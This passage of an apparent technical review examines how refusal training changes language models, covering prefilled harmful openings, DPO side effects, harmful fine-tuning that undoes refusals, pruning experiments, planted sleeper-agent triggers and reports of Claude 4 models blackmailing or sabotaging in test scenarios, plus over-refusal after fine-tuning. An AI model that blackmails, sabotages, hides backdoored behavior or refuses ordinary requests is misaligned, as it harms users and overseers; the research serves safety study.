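All three trained models look the same on ordinary requests. In the last row, the model barely learned to turn back, even though the grader would have rewarded it for doing so.

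The result depends heavily on how often the reference model turns back after a bad opening. If that rate had been 20% instead of 2%, the same calculation would have raised it to about 99%. A forced-entry test on the reference model, before any safety training, can therefore help predict what the training will change. A model that already turns back fairly often may learn to do so reliably from ordinary reinforcement learning, while a model that hardly ever does will probably learn only to avoid the opening.

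Developers can also change q directly. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, a method that starts some training replies with reasoning that already leans towards the wrong answer. For harmful requests, this reasoning comes from a model with weak safety training, and the model in training has to override it to earn a high reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that RECAP bases this reward only on the final answer. The models still learned to recover, and the improvement carried over to ordinary inputs. An outcome reward can therefore train recovery if training visits the states from which the model has to recover. This suggests that when a model doesn't learn to recover, the reason is that training rarely visits those states, rather than that the harm is already settled by then, at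 least where the grader accepts a late refusal.

Young's theory better predicts where the change occurs if a developer moves the decision. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment before its decision. The trained model's divergence from the untrained one grows during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, as the theory would predict. But the training also made the reply after the decision more resistant, so it changed more than the decision.

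Shared parameters may explain part of that. In an appendix, Young drops the assumption that each position has its own parameters and finds that training can then change the distribution past the horizon as a side effect. This predicts that a trained model will differ from the reference model at late positions without turning back any more often. Young calls such changes irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with expected harm. But once harm is settled, any change is uncorrelated with it. If the grader scores a broken recipe as highly for harm as a working one, the side effect could ruin the recipe without changing the score.

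### Confidence in continuing

Lyu and colleagues reach a similar prediction without using a harm score. They start from a base model's tendency to continue a reply as it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, this means that for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives the next token of the supplied reply a probability above 1 − ε.

Such confidence makes a distribution hard to change. A language model uses the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. If a token has probability p, raising its score increases p at the rate p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient of the next-token distribution at late positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how fast the scores change with the parameters.

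The main theorem extends this from one training step to many, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A small update leaves the late distributions nearly as confident as before, so the next update also has little effect on them. If the step size is small enough, they are still within a chosen distance of the base model's distributions after K steps.

The conditions restrict the theorem considerably:

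- The limit on the step size shrinks in proportion to the number of steps and the largest gradient, so it caps the total distance that training can move the parameters. The theorem covers short training runs, and longer ones could still change late positions.
- Lyu and colleagues take it as given that training does align the first few tokens. They prove only that the later ones stay put.
- The confidence they measured levelled off at around 0.5. At ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound promises no reduction at all. They present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption.

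The mechanism is still plausible, and the push towards turning back already includes it as the factor r(1 − r). When r is 2%, this factor is 0.0196, about a thirteenth of its maximum of 0.25. Confidence therefore makes turning back hard to learn even from the bad openings that do come up in training.

Both accounts apply best to behaviors that a model commits to at the start of a reply. Swearing is different because the model can curse or not in each new sentence, which makes the next words less predictable. Training against it should therefore produce gradients throughout the reply. Training will probably have shallow results for recipes and deeper ones for habits of style.

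### Supervised training on refusals

Supervised fine-tuning on refusals minimizes

− Σ_t log P(r_{t+1} | request, r₁, …, r_t)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of a refusal that someone has written. Every term conditions on the request and on a refusal so far. If the data contain only clean refusals, no term conditions on a harmful opening, so the loss is the same whatever the model does after one. The continuation can change only through parameters that it shares with refusals.

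The loss does not keep the continuation from changing either. Fan describes supervised fine-tuning as finding the model with the smallest KL divergence from the data distribution to the model, which leaves out the reference model. Without the reference model, the entry probability also has no lower limit beyond what the data sets. KL-penalized training with a gap of 10β stops at a definite entry probability, whereas training only on refusals keeps lowering it for as long as training lasts. If one reply in a thousand in the data complies, the target entry probability is 0.001.

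These limits come from the data, not the loss function. Fan shows that if a developer samples replies from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β) and fine-tunes on the result, the best fit approximates the KL-penalized optimum. In the running example with a lenient grader, about 0.9% of the weighted data would open badly, and 99.8% of those replies would turn back. The same loss would then train recovery, because the data contain examples of it. A developer who cleaned the data by deleting every reply with a bad opening would remove those examples.

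### Preference losses

When developers train refusals with DPO or a similar method, the rejected reply in each pair is often a harmful answer. The loss then conditions on harmful openings, because it includes the probability of each token of that answer given the tokens before it.

The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two whole replies (measured relative to the reference model in DPO). A margin of 10 can come entirely from the first token. The base model is also least certain about early tokens, so their probabilities are likely to change first.

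Later tokens may also change with enough training. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected token pushes its score down with a strength of 1 − p, which grows as the token's probability p falls, while the upward push on a preferred token fades as that token becomes more probable. But DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. Even if a late harmful token becomes less probable, the lost probability goes to whatever else the model might write there, which could be a synonym instead of a refusal.

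Depending only on the margin causes another problem, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call gradient entanglement. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

preferred: C × ( |g_w|² − g_w · g_l )

rejected: C × ( g_w · g_l − |g_l|² )

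where C is positive and g_w · g_l is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. The margin always grows, or at worst stays the same. But the preferred reply becomes more probable only if the inner product is smaller than |g_w|², and the rejected one becomes less probable only if it is smaller than |g_l|².

Suppose the inner product is 1.5. If |g_w|² is 1 and |g_l|² is 4, the preferred reply changes by −0.5C and the rejected reply by −2.5C, so both become less probable. If the two sizes are swapped, the changes are +2.5C and +0.5C, so the rejected, harmful reply becomes more probable even though the loss has fallen.

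DPO can make the preferred reply less probable, and this problem is worse when the two replies share wording. For a simplified model and two replies that differ in one token, Yuan and colleagues proved that a DPO step raises the probability of the preferred reply's token at the difference, lowers the probabilities of the tokens after it, and leaves those before it unchanged. They then trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to name the sentiment of short messages. The preferred reply became more probable when it was a single word. It became less probable when both replies continued with the same words after the differing one, and the drop was larger when this shared ending was longer.

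In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues found that the probability replies lose during preference training can go to replies with the opposite meaning. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the effect to pairs whose two replies have similar internal representations in the model, and removing those pairs from the data prevented it.

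So preference training on refusals can raise the entry probability, though the arguments about the KL-penalized optimum give no reason to expect this. DPO is derived from the same objective, but a finite set of pairs does not determine its optimum. It is worth tracking the preferred and rejected log-probabilities separately, along with the entry probability, because any probability these replies lose may have gone to harmful replies that appear in none of the pairs.

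### Is the training merely unfinished?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that safety training starts to change the whole reply, but the training signal at later positions is too weak to complete the change. They attribute this weakness to two features of sequential text. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient. Early tokens also influence the prediction of every token after them, so the parameters that produce them receive contributions from more terms of the loss.

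They treat base-favored tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, as a sign of unfinished learning. They counted about 45 of these at early positions of replies to harmful requests and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary requests. Most were punctuation and formatting. This is weak evidence of unfinished learning because both distributions sum to one, so wherever they differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability, even after training has finished.

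An intervention by Bach and colleagues gives stronger evidence. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token the base model favored, in proportion to the difference between the two models. When the model was given four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating the effect of safety training made the model turn back, so that training must have had some useful effect after the opening, but one too weak to show. This counts against a change of exactly zero there and fits the gradient calculation, in which the chance of turning back rose from 2% to 2.5%, a shift that a large enough multiplier would turn into near-certainty. However, four tokens is a short opening and may not have strongly committed the model to a harmful answer.

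Bach and colleagues also trained models to suppress base-favored tokens, which cut the rate of harmful replies after a supplied opening from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. But this training used pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, so it conditioned on harmful openings. Its success shows that a different objective can change later positions, but not that more of the original training would have.

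Some evidence suggests that more training of the same kind is not enough to make a model turn back once a harmful answer has begun. As a baseline, Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training, further supervised training on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions. When 25 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the model still produced harmful output for about 75% of requests. A better test would continue training on one objective for much longer and run a forced-entry test at regular intervals. If the training is just unfinished, the model should turn back more and more often. If no loss term conditions on bad openings, any improvement would have to come through shared parameters.

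### A checklist for a given objective

1. List the prefixes that the loss conditions on. If none of them starts the behavior, expect entry to change, and the later factors to change only as a side effect.
2. Find out how the grader scores a reply that starts the behavior and then abandons it. If it scores the same as a completed one, the reward gives no reason to turn back.
3. Measure how often the reference model turns back after a supplied opening. At a few percent or less, ordinary reinforcement learning will probably cut entry first and then have too few bad openings left to learn from.
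4. Check whether training supplies such openings itself. If it does, and the grader rewards turning back, expect the exit probability to rise.
5. Ask whether the reward distinguishes working content from broken content. If it doesn't, and the data contain no altered content, expect the continuation mechanism to survive except for damage through shared parameters.
6. For preference pairs, look for preferred and rejected replies that resemble each other. If there are many, even the direction of the change in entry is uncertain.

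## Measuring what refusal training changed

A developer can check these predictions by comparing a refusal-trained model with its base model. The comparison can use any text, including harmful answers that the trained model would almost never write by itself. Researchers have mostly compared open-weight models far smaller than today's leading ones, because outsiders rarely have access to both versions of a commercial model.

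### Comparing the output distributions

The term shallow alignment goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, who compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They needed texts in which the behavior had already started. So they took the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and generated a harmful answer to each with a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, a version that no longer refused. At every position k of every answer, they then computed

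KL( chat model's next-token distribution ‖ base model's next-token distribution )

with both models reading the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

A small divergence can still matter. Suppose refusal training raises the exit probability from 0.1% to 1% per token. The divergence is only 0.014 at each position, about a sixteenth of the 0.22 at the choice between entering and refusing in the worked example. But the change lowers the staying factor over 100 tokens from 0.90 to 0.37. A curve that looks flat and close to zero could hide a change of that size, so it is safer to run a forced-entry test as well.

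Qi and colleagues gave the chat models the first k tokens of the same harmful answers and let them continue. As k increased, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Refusal training had not changed the staying factor enough to reliably bring the models back to refusing.

They also ran the opposite test by giving base models the first words of a refusal. The table shows how often the base models' replies to the HEx-PHI instructions were harmful.

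| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text how a sentence that begins "I cannot" usually continues. A developer can therefore get most of the visible safety by making such openings more likely. The chat models began most of their replies to these instructions with a few stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of them with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

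However, the base models sometimes abandoned a refusal after its first two words, while the chat models never produced a harmful reply after any of these openings. So refusal training probably also changed the models' behavior after the opening, making them less likely to abandon a refusal. The divergence on harmful answers could not have detected this because it covers only texts in which the model has already complied.

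In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions. They had the Instruct model reply and measured how much more probability it gave each token than the base model did, averaged over all positions. The ten tokens with the largest gains included "I", "cannot", "but", "assistant" and the comma. Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens at every generation step cut the rate of harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. Doing the same with 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%.

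Banning the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%. More than half of the replies were still harmless without the usual vocabulary of refusal, so other words can partly replace it. A model forced to write without "I" or commas may also produce text too poor to count as harmful. The list shows which words refusal training favors, but it is weak evidence of how much the model depends on them.

### How much the first token decides

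A side effect of a time-saving technique provides more direct evidence about the opening. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and operators can save time by using fewer of them. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) found that using fewer experts can weaken refusal while barely affecting general accuracy. They gave Qwen1.5-MoE 472 harmful requests inside a template that forbade apologies and disclaimers. The share of harmful replies rose from 46.6% with the usual four experts per token to 65.0% with three.

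Of the 101 replies that changed from safe to harmful, 92 already differed from the original reply at the first generated token. That alone doesn't prove that the first token mattered, since any two replies have to diverge somewhere. So Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reduced the experts for only part of the computation:

- Using fewer experts just for the prompt and the first token, then all of them for the rest, reproduced 91% of the increase in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in another model, OLMoE.
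- Using all experts for the prompt and the first token, then fewer for the rest, left an increase of at most 0.9 percentage points in the three models they tested this way.

The reduced network could generate nearly the whole reply without making it more harmful, as long as the reply had started properly. The network was reduced to make serving cheaper, so the percentages do not measure what refusal training did. But in these models, a change that was not aimed at safety affected the behavior almost entirely by changing how replies started.

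Entry also depends on what happens before the model writes anything. In OLMoE, almost the whole increase came from processing the earlier part of the prompt with fewer experts, and in Qwen1.5-MoE about 40% did. The first token does not always account for the increase. It did not in DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues added later as a check. On 889 new requests, protecting the first eight tokens removed 90% of the increase, while protecting only the first removed 81%. When a template dictated the opening words of Ling-lite's reply, protecting the first eight tokens did not help, because the dictated words filled those positions and the model's own choice came after them.

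Entry has to be located differently in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. They tracked an internal signal associated with refusal at each token. While the models read a harmful request, the signal in the reasoning models stayed fairly close to that in their counterparts, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token. On a normalized measure, the gap between the two kinds of model widened by 189% for the 8B pair and 100% for the 14B pair, but by only 20% for the 7B pair, whose two models are less closely related.

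The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse, so counting "Okay" as entry would overestimate the behavior. But the first word had a large effect. When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token such as "Safety", harmful replies fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. The eight-token opening "Let's think about safety first." reduced them slightly less, to 24.6% and 10.5%. These models had been trained to reason, with no attempt to remove their refusals. The training had apparently made refusal less likely without removing the earlier response to harmful requests.

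### What harmful fine-tuning reverses

If refusal training mainly changes entry, a little training in the other direction should undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Before this fine-tuning, 1.5% of its replies to harmful instructions were harmful. That rose to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens of the answers, and the model's distribution also changed most there.

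Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured how likely five models that can write code were to begin a refusal, before and after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. They listed 22 ways of opening a refusal and added up the probabilities each model gave them. The average total ranged across models from 0.52 to 0.92 before fine-tuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 after. On three sets of requests for malicious code, the average share of harmful replies rose from 52% to 95%.

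A second experiment shows that the opening is only part of the explanation. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on harmful examples about cyberattacks, then sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely the model still was to open with a refusal.

| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Opened with a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
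| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 began by refusing and then gave harmful content. A test that looks for "I'm sorry" in the first line would have recorded all 83 as safe. The entry probability was low at the first token but had become high after a refusal opening. The training answers complied with the requests, so the change after a refusal probably came through parameters that the two contexts share.

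Tian and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage, and testing parts of their defense separately helps show where it occurs. During harmful fine-tuning, they kept the distribution of the first token close to the original model's on eight sample requests. On average, 72% of replies to harmful requests were still harmful, compared with 95% without a defense. Training the model at the same time to complete an entire refusal lowered this to 23%. Constraining the first token on eight requests may have been too weak to protect it on others. But adding only the first word of the refusal to the training left the rate at 62%, so most of the benefit came from the later words.

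After harmful fine-tuning with no defense, the models fully refused 59% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 4% before. They could still refuse, but their refusals had become badly matched to the requests.

### Recognizing harm, refusing and answering

The fine-tuned models' internal values still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these values at the last token of the prompt in three models. In the later layers, the classifiers separated 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same models gave harmful replies to at least 97% of requests on a harmful-code benchmark. Because Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each version of a model, the result shows that the information was still available, but not that the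 model used it as before.

Earlier studies had separated some of these abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two of these studies. Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO makes a model bypass the toxic behavior it learned in pretraining without erasing it, and that intervening on the model's internal values can bring the behavior back. Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Several groups have also found that refusal depends largely on a low-dimensional feature of a model's internal values.

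These studies explain how a model can recognize a harmful request and still comply, but not how the continuation mechanism produces the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues investigated this mechanism by deleting parameters.

### Finding parameters that harmful answers need

Their method looks for parameters that matter for harmful answers and not for ordinary tasks. For each model, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and collected answers to 412 harmful requests. They then gave every parameter w a score:

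score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on a harmful answer, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Setting a parameter w to zero changes L by approximately −score(w). If a parameter is 0.5 and the gradient there is −0.02, its score is their product, −0.01, so deleting it raises the loss by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer slightly less probable. The parameters with the most negative scores are the candidates for deletion.

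Many of the candidate parameters might be useful for any kind of text, so Orgad and colleagues scored all parameters again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected those with the highest scores. They set the remaining candidates to zero. In the three main models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters), this removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

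The score covers the whole answer, including its first words, so it can also pick out parameters that only suppress refusal. A fair test of the continuation mechanism therefore has to both supply the opening of the answer and disable refusal. Orgad and colleagues tested the models under these two conditions, separately and together, using an automatic grader called StrongREJECT. It gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a reply that complies with specific and relevant information. When the opening is supplied, the StrongREJECT score therefore reflects both whether the model keeps complying and how specific and relevant its answer is.

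With an opening supplied, deletion reduced the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 in the Llama model and from 0.17 to almost zero in the 14B Qwen model. Given the start of a harmful answer, the pruned models usually switched to refusing, so the exit probability had risen. When they were also unable to refuse, they often wrote repetitive or incoherent text, so the content had become worse too.

The effect was weaker under the hardest conditions. On requests from a different benchmark, with an opening supplied and refusal disabled, the Llama model's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. A long prompt could also bring back some of the behavior. When the request followed 16 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, the pruned Llama model scored 0.245, slightly higher than the unpruned model's 0.218. With 256 such exchanges,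 the pruned model scored 0.239 and the unpruned model 0.425. The pruned Qwen models stayed below 0.05 throughout. The Llama model could apparently imitate examples in its context without the deleted parameters.

Two controls suggest that the choice of parameters mattered. Deleting the same number of random parameters of similar size, from the same parts of the network, had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. Deleting the next-ranked candidates reduced harmful answers less than deleting the top-ranked ones, and the difference was largest when refusal was disabled.

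### How separate the mechanism is

Different kinds of harmful answers share some of these parameters. Orgad and colleagues chose parameters using only one category of harm, such as malware, after removing every example that also belonged to the category they meant to test. Deleting those parameters also greatly reduced harmful answers about other subjects, including hate speech and physical harm. The parameter sets for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but almost not at all with the set for answering trivia questions.

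So the mechanism isn't a separate store of dangerous facts for each subject. In a related problem called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Deleting the parameters for harmful answers only occasionally reduced this misbehavior, and by less than deleting parameters chosen to reduce it.

The same method failed to isolate factual knowledge. When Orgad and colleagues deleted parameters that the models needed for trivia questions, harmful answers got worse roughly in step with factual accuracy. This makes it less likely that the method would find a separate part for whatever ability it is applied to.

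Harmful answers and refusal show a double dissociation, a pattern neuroscientists look for in patients with brain injuries. If one injury impairs only speech and another only comprehension, the two abilities probably rely on partly different tissue. Deleting the parameters for harmful answers left the models able to refuse, and deleting those for refusal left them able to give harmful answers. The pruned models could also still explain why a request was harmful when they were given an opening that got them past a refusal. Their explanations scored 4.2 out of 5 for the Llama model, down from 4.6, and 3.9 for the 14B Qwen model, down from 5.0.

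The separation was imperfect. The pruned Llama model called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. It also refused 70% of ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The Qwen models often apologized before answering these questions. Anyone using this method to remove a behavior would have to test the model on closely related subjects, because standard benchmarks may show little of the damage there.

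Refusal also depends on fewer layers than harmful answers do. These models have between 32 and 64 layers. Orgad and colleagues started with a set of parameters whose deletion disabled refusal, then searched for the shortest run of layers in which deleting only part of the set had the same effect. Five to seven consecutive layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of the total. For harmful answers, no run of half the layers reproduced the full effect in either Qwen model. One such run did in the Llama model, but no run of a quarter of the layers within it was enough. This fits the idea of refusal as a gate in front of a larger system. The layers differed between models, so a developer can't assume that a location found in one model will hold for another.

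### Necessary is not sufficient

The experiment shows that harmful answers need the deleted parameters, but not that those parameters make up the continuation mechanism by themselves. Orgad and colleagues note that keeping only the selected parameters and setting all the others to zero leaves a model that cannot function. Writing working instructions also takes grammar, planning and knowledge of the subject. The parameters for those serve harmless tasks as well, and the method deliberately protected many of them.

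A behavior can have more than one necessary set of parameters. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by deleting either of two sets that overlapped by only 0.02%. Finding one set whose removal stops a behavior therefore doesn't show that the behavior is located there.

The parameters are also necessary only while the rest of the network stays unchanged. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the models chemistry or programming from scratch, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

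The recovery was incomplete, however. Orgad and colleagues had another model rate how useful each reply would be to someone with bad intentions, not counting what the supplied opening already contained. Unpruned models with the same fine-tuning had a median score of 9 out of 10. The pruned models' scores were lower overall, with more replies between 1 and 4. Some of these had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable information. StrongREJECT often scored such replies nearly as high as real instructions, so a relearning test with that grader alone would have overestimated the recovery.

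### Preference training reorganized the mechanism

Orgad and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training and found that the continuation mechanism had changed. The results above would otherwise fit a simpler account, in which pretraining builds the mechanism and refusal training only puts a gate in front of it.

They used several finished models and OLMo-3-7B, which has saved versions from each stage of its training. For each model or saved version, they searched for the largest reduction in harmful answers that deletion could achieve while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most 10 percentage points. This reduction will be small if harmful answers and general ability depend on the same parameters. The first two columns of figures in the table give StrongREJECT scores before any deletion, and the last gives the largest reduction with an opening supplied and refusal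 disabled.

| Model | Opening supplied | Opening supplied, refusal disabled | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 0.70 | 0.66 | 39.7% |
| OLMo after supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| OLMo after preference training (DPO) | 0.28 | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| OLMo after reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.79 | 97.0% |
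| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.64 | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.66 | 91.8% |

Every model scored at least 0.60 when it was given an opening and its refusal was disabled. OLMo scored about the same before and after preference training. In every model, the continuation mechanism was still usable after training.

Preference training lowered OLMo's score after a supplied opening from 0.59 to 0.28. Disabling refusal raised the score to 0.64, so the drop came from a higher exit probability, with the model turning back more often after the opening, rather than from worse content. Preference losses can produce this kind of change beyond entry because they condition on rejected answers. The reinforcement learning that followed, which did not train refusal any further, reversed part of the change.

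How far such changes go depends on the model. With an opening supplied, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.59 and the chat version 0.17, while the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.66 and 0.58. Refusal training can therefore fairly be called shallow for the Llama model, but much less so for the Qwen model, although both still produced harmful answers once they could not refuse.

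After supervised fine-tuning, deletion could remove only 38.5% of OLMo's harmful answers within the accuracy budget. After preference training, it could remove 94.1%, the largest reduction. The parameters that harmful answers depended on had become easier to separate from those for general knowledge. No test of the outputs would have found this change, because the answers were as harmful as before.

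This result counts against a strict version of the independent causal mechanisms principle, because training aimed at refusal seems to have changed how the network produces the refused content. It also limits what a forced-entry test can prove, because a model may give the same answers as before while computing them differently.

The cause is still uncertain. Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment training first adds a gate and then, with further training, concentrates the parameters that harmful answers depend on. They note that only a controlled experiment could show whether DPO itself was responsible, since the OLMo stages differ in their data and amount of training as well as in their objective. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, harmful answers could already be reduced by 97% when the model was given an opening, which they attribute to examples of refusal in its pretraining data.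 Size also matters. Among the Qwen chat models, harmful answers were inseparable from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a considerable loss of that ability at 7 billion, and easiest to separate at 14 and 32 billion.

The order of parameter deletion and preference training may matter for a developer who intends to remove harmful content as well as block it. In OLMo, deleting parameters within the accuracy budget before preference training would have left most of the harmful content in place. Even with twice that budget, the largest reduction was 55%.

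## Deciding whether a lower entry probability is enough

Editing the continuation mechanism can damage abilities people want to keep, so a developer should first find out whether lowering the entry probability is enough. The answer depends on who or what can start the behavior once the model is in use.

| What starts the behavior | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Chance, over many ordinary requests | Entry, until the expected number of cases is tolerable |
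| A context that training did not cover | Entry, in that context as well |
| Text that a user writes | Staying or content, unless the operator can limit or filter the text |
| An opening that a user supplies | Staying or content, unless the operator can refuse the opening |
| Someone who holds the weights | Content, in a way that survives retraining |

### Ordinary use at volume

If nobody is trying to start the behavior, the expected number of entries is the entry probability times the number of requests. With an entry probability of 0.00001, a million requests produce about ten entries. If the completion rate after entry is 0.72, as in the worked example, about seven of those lead to the completed behavior. The chance of no entries in a million requests is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000.

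Whether ten is too many depends on the behavior. Ten swear words in a million replies would bother hardly anyone, but ten sets of instructions for a poison might be unacceptable. A developer who can tolerate one completed case per million requests needs an entry probability below about 0.0000014. Training can plausibly reach that level, because lowering the entry probability from 0.2 to 0.00001 requires a shift of 10.1 in log-odds, and each further factor of ten requires only another 2.3.

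Confirming that the entry probability is that low is harder. If n replies contain no entry, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.00001 therefore takes about 300,000 clean replies, and showing that it is below 0.0000014 takes about two million. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can instead add up the probabilities of known openings. This takes far fewer requests but misses unknown openings.

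Retries also count as volume. Someone who sends the same request 100,000 times, with an entry probability of 0.00001 each time, has a 63% chance of at least one entry.

### Contexts that training did not cover

A model has a separate entry probability in each context, and its overall entry probability is the average of these, weighted by how often each context occurs. Suppose a developer trains on chat requests until the entry probability in chat falls to 0.000001, but one request in a thousand comes from a setting that the training didn't cover, where the probability is still 0.2. A million requests then produce about 201 entries, 200 of them in that setting. More chat training can prevent at most one of the 201. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have only an 18% chance of including any entry.

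Hubinger and colleagues created such a split on purpose in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the input. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the misbehavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke it. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger, so the behavior became harder to find. Because the researchers planted the trigger themselves, their work shows that such a split can survive training, but not how often one arises by accident.

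In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one that did arise by accident, in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tests place a model in a fictional scenario with tools, a strong goal and an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes took the opportunity. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues concluded that outside that setting the models mostly fell back on what they had learned in pretraining. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

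They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of data. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior in the three tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
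| Chats in which it advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Although the last two rows look equally good, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in a separate automated audit, while the model trained on advice did better there than the others. The same pattern appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

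A low entry probability in one context is weak evidence about the probability in another, especially if the developer trained on the first. Training on the advice data generalized better, apparently because of the reasoning in the replies. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow Anthropic's statement of its intended values, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%. These tests measure whether the model goes through with the act, so they do not show whether the training changed only the entry probability.

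How far training generalizes also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if those documents differed.

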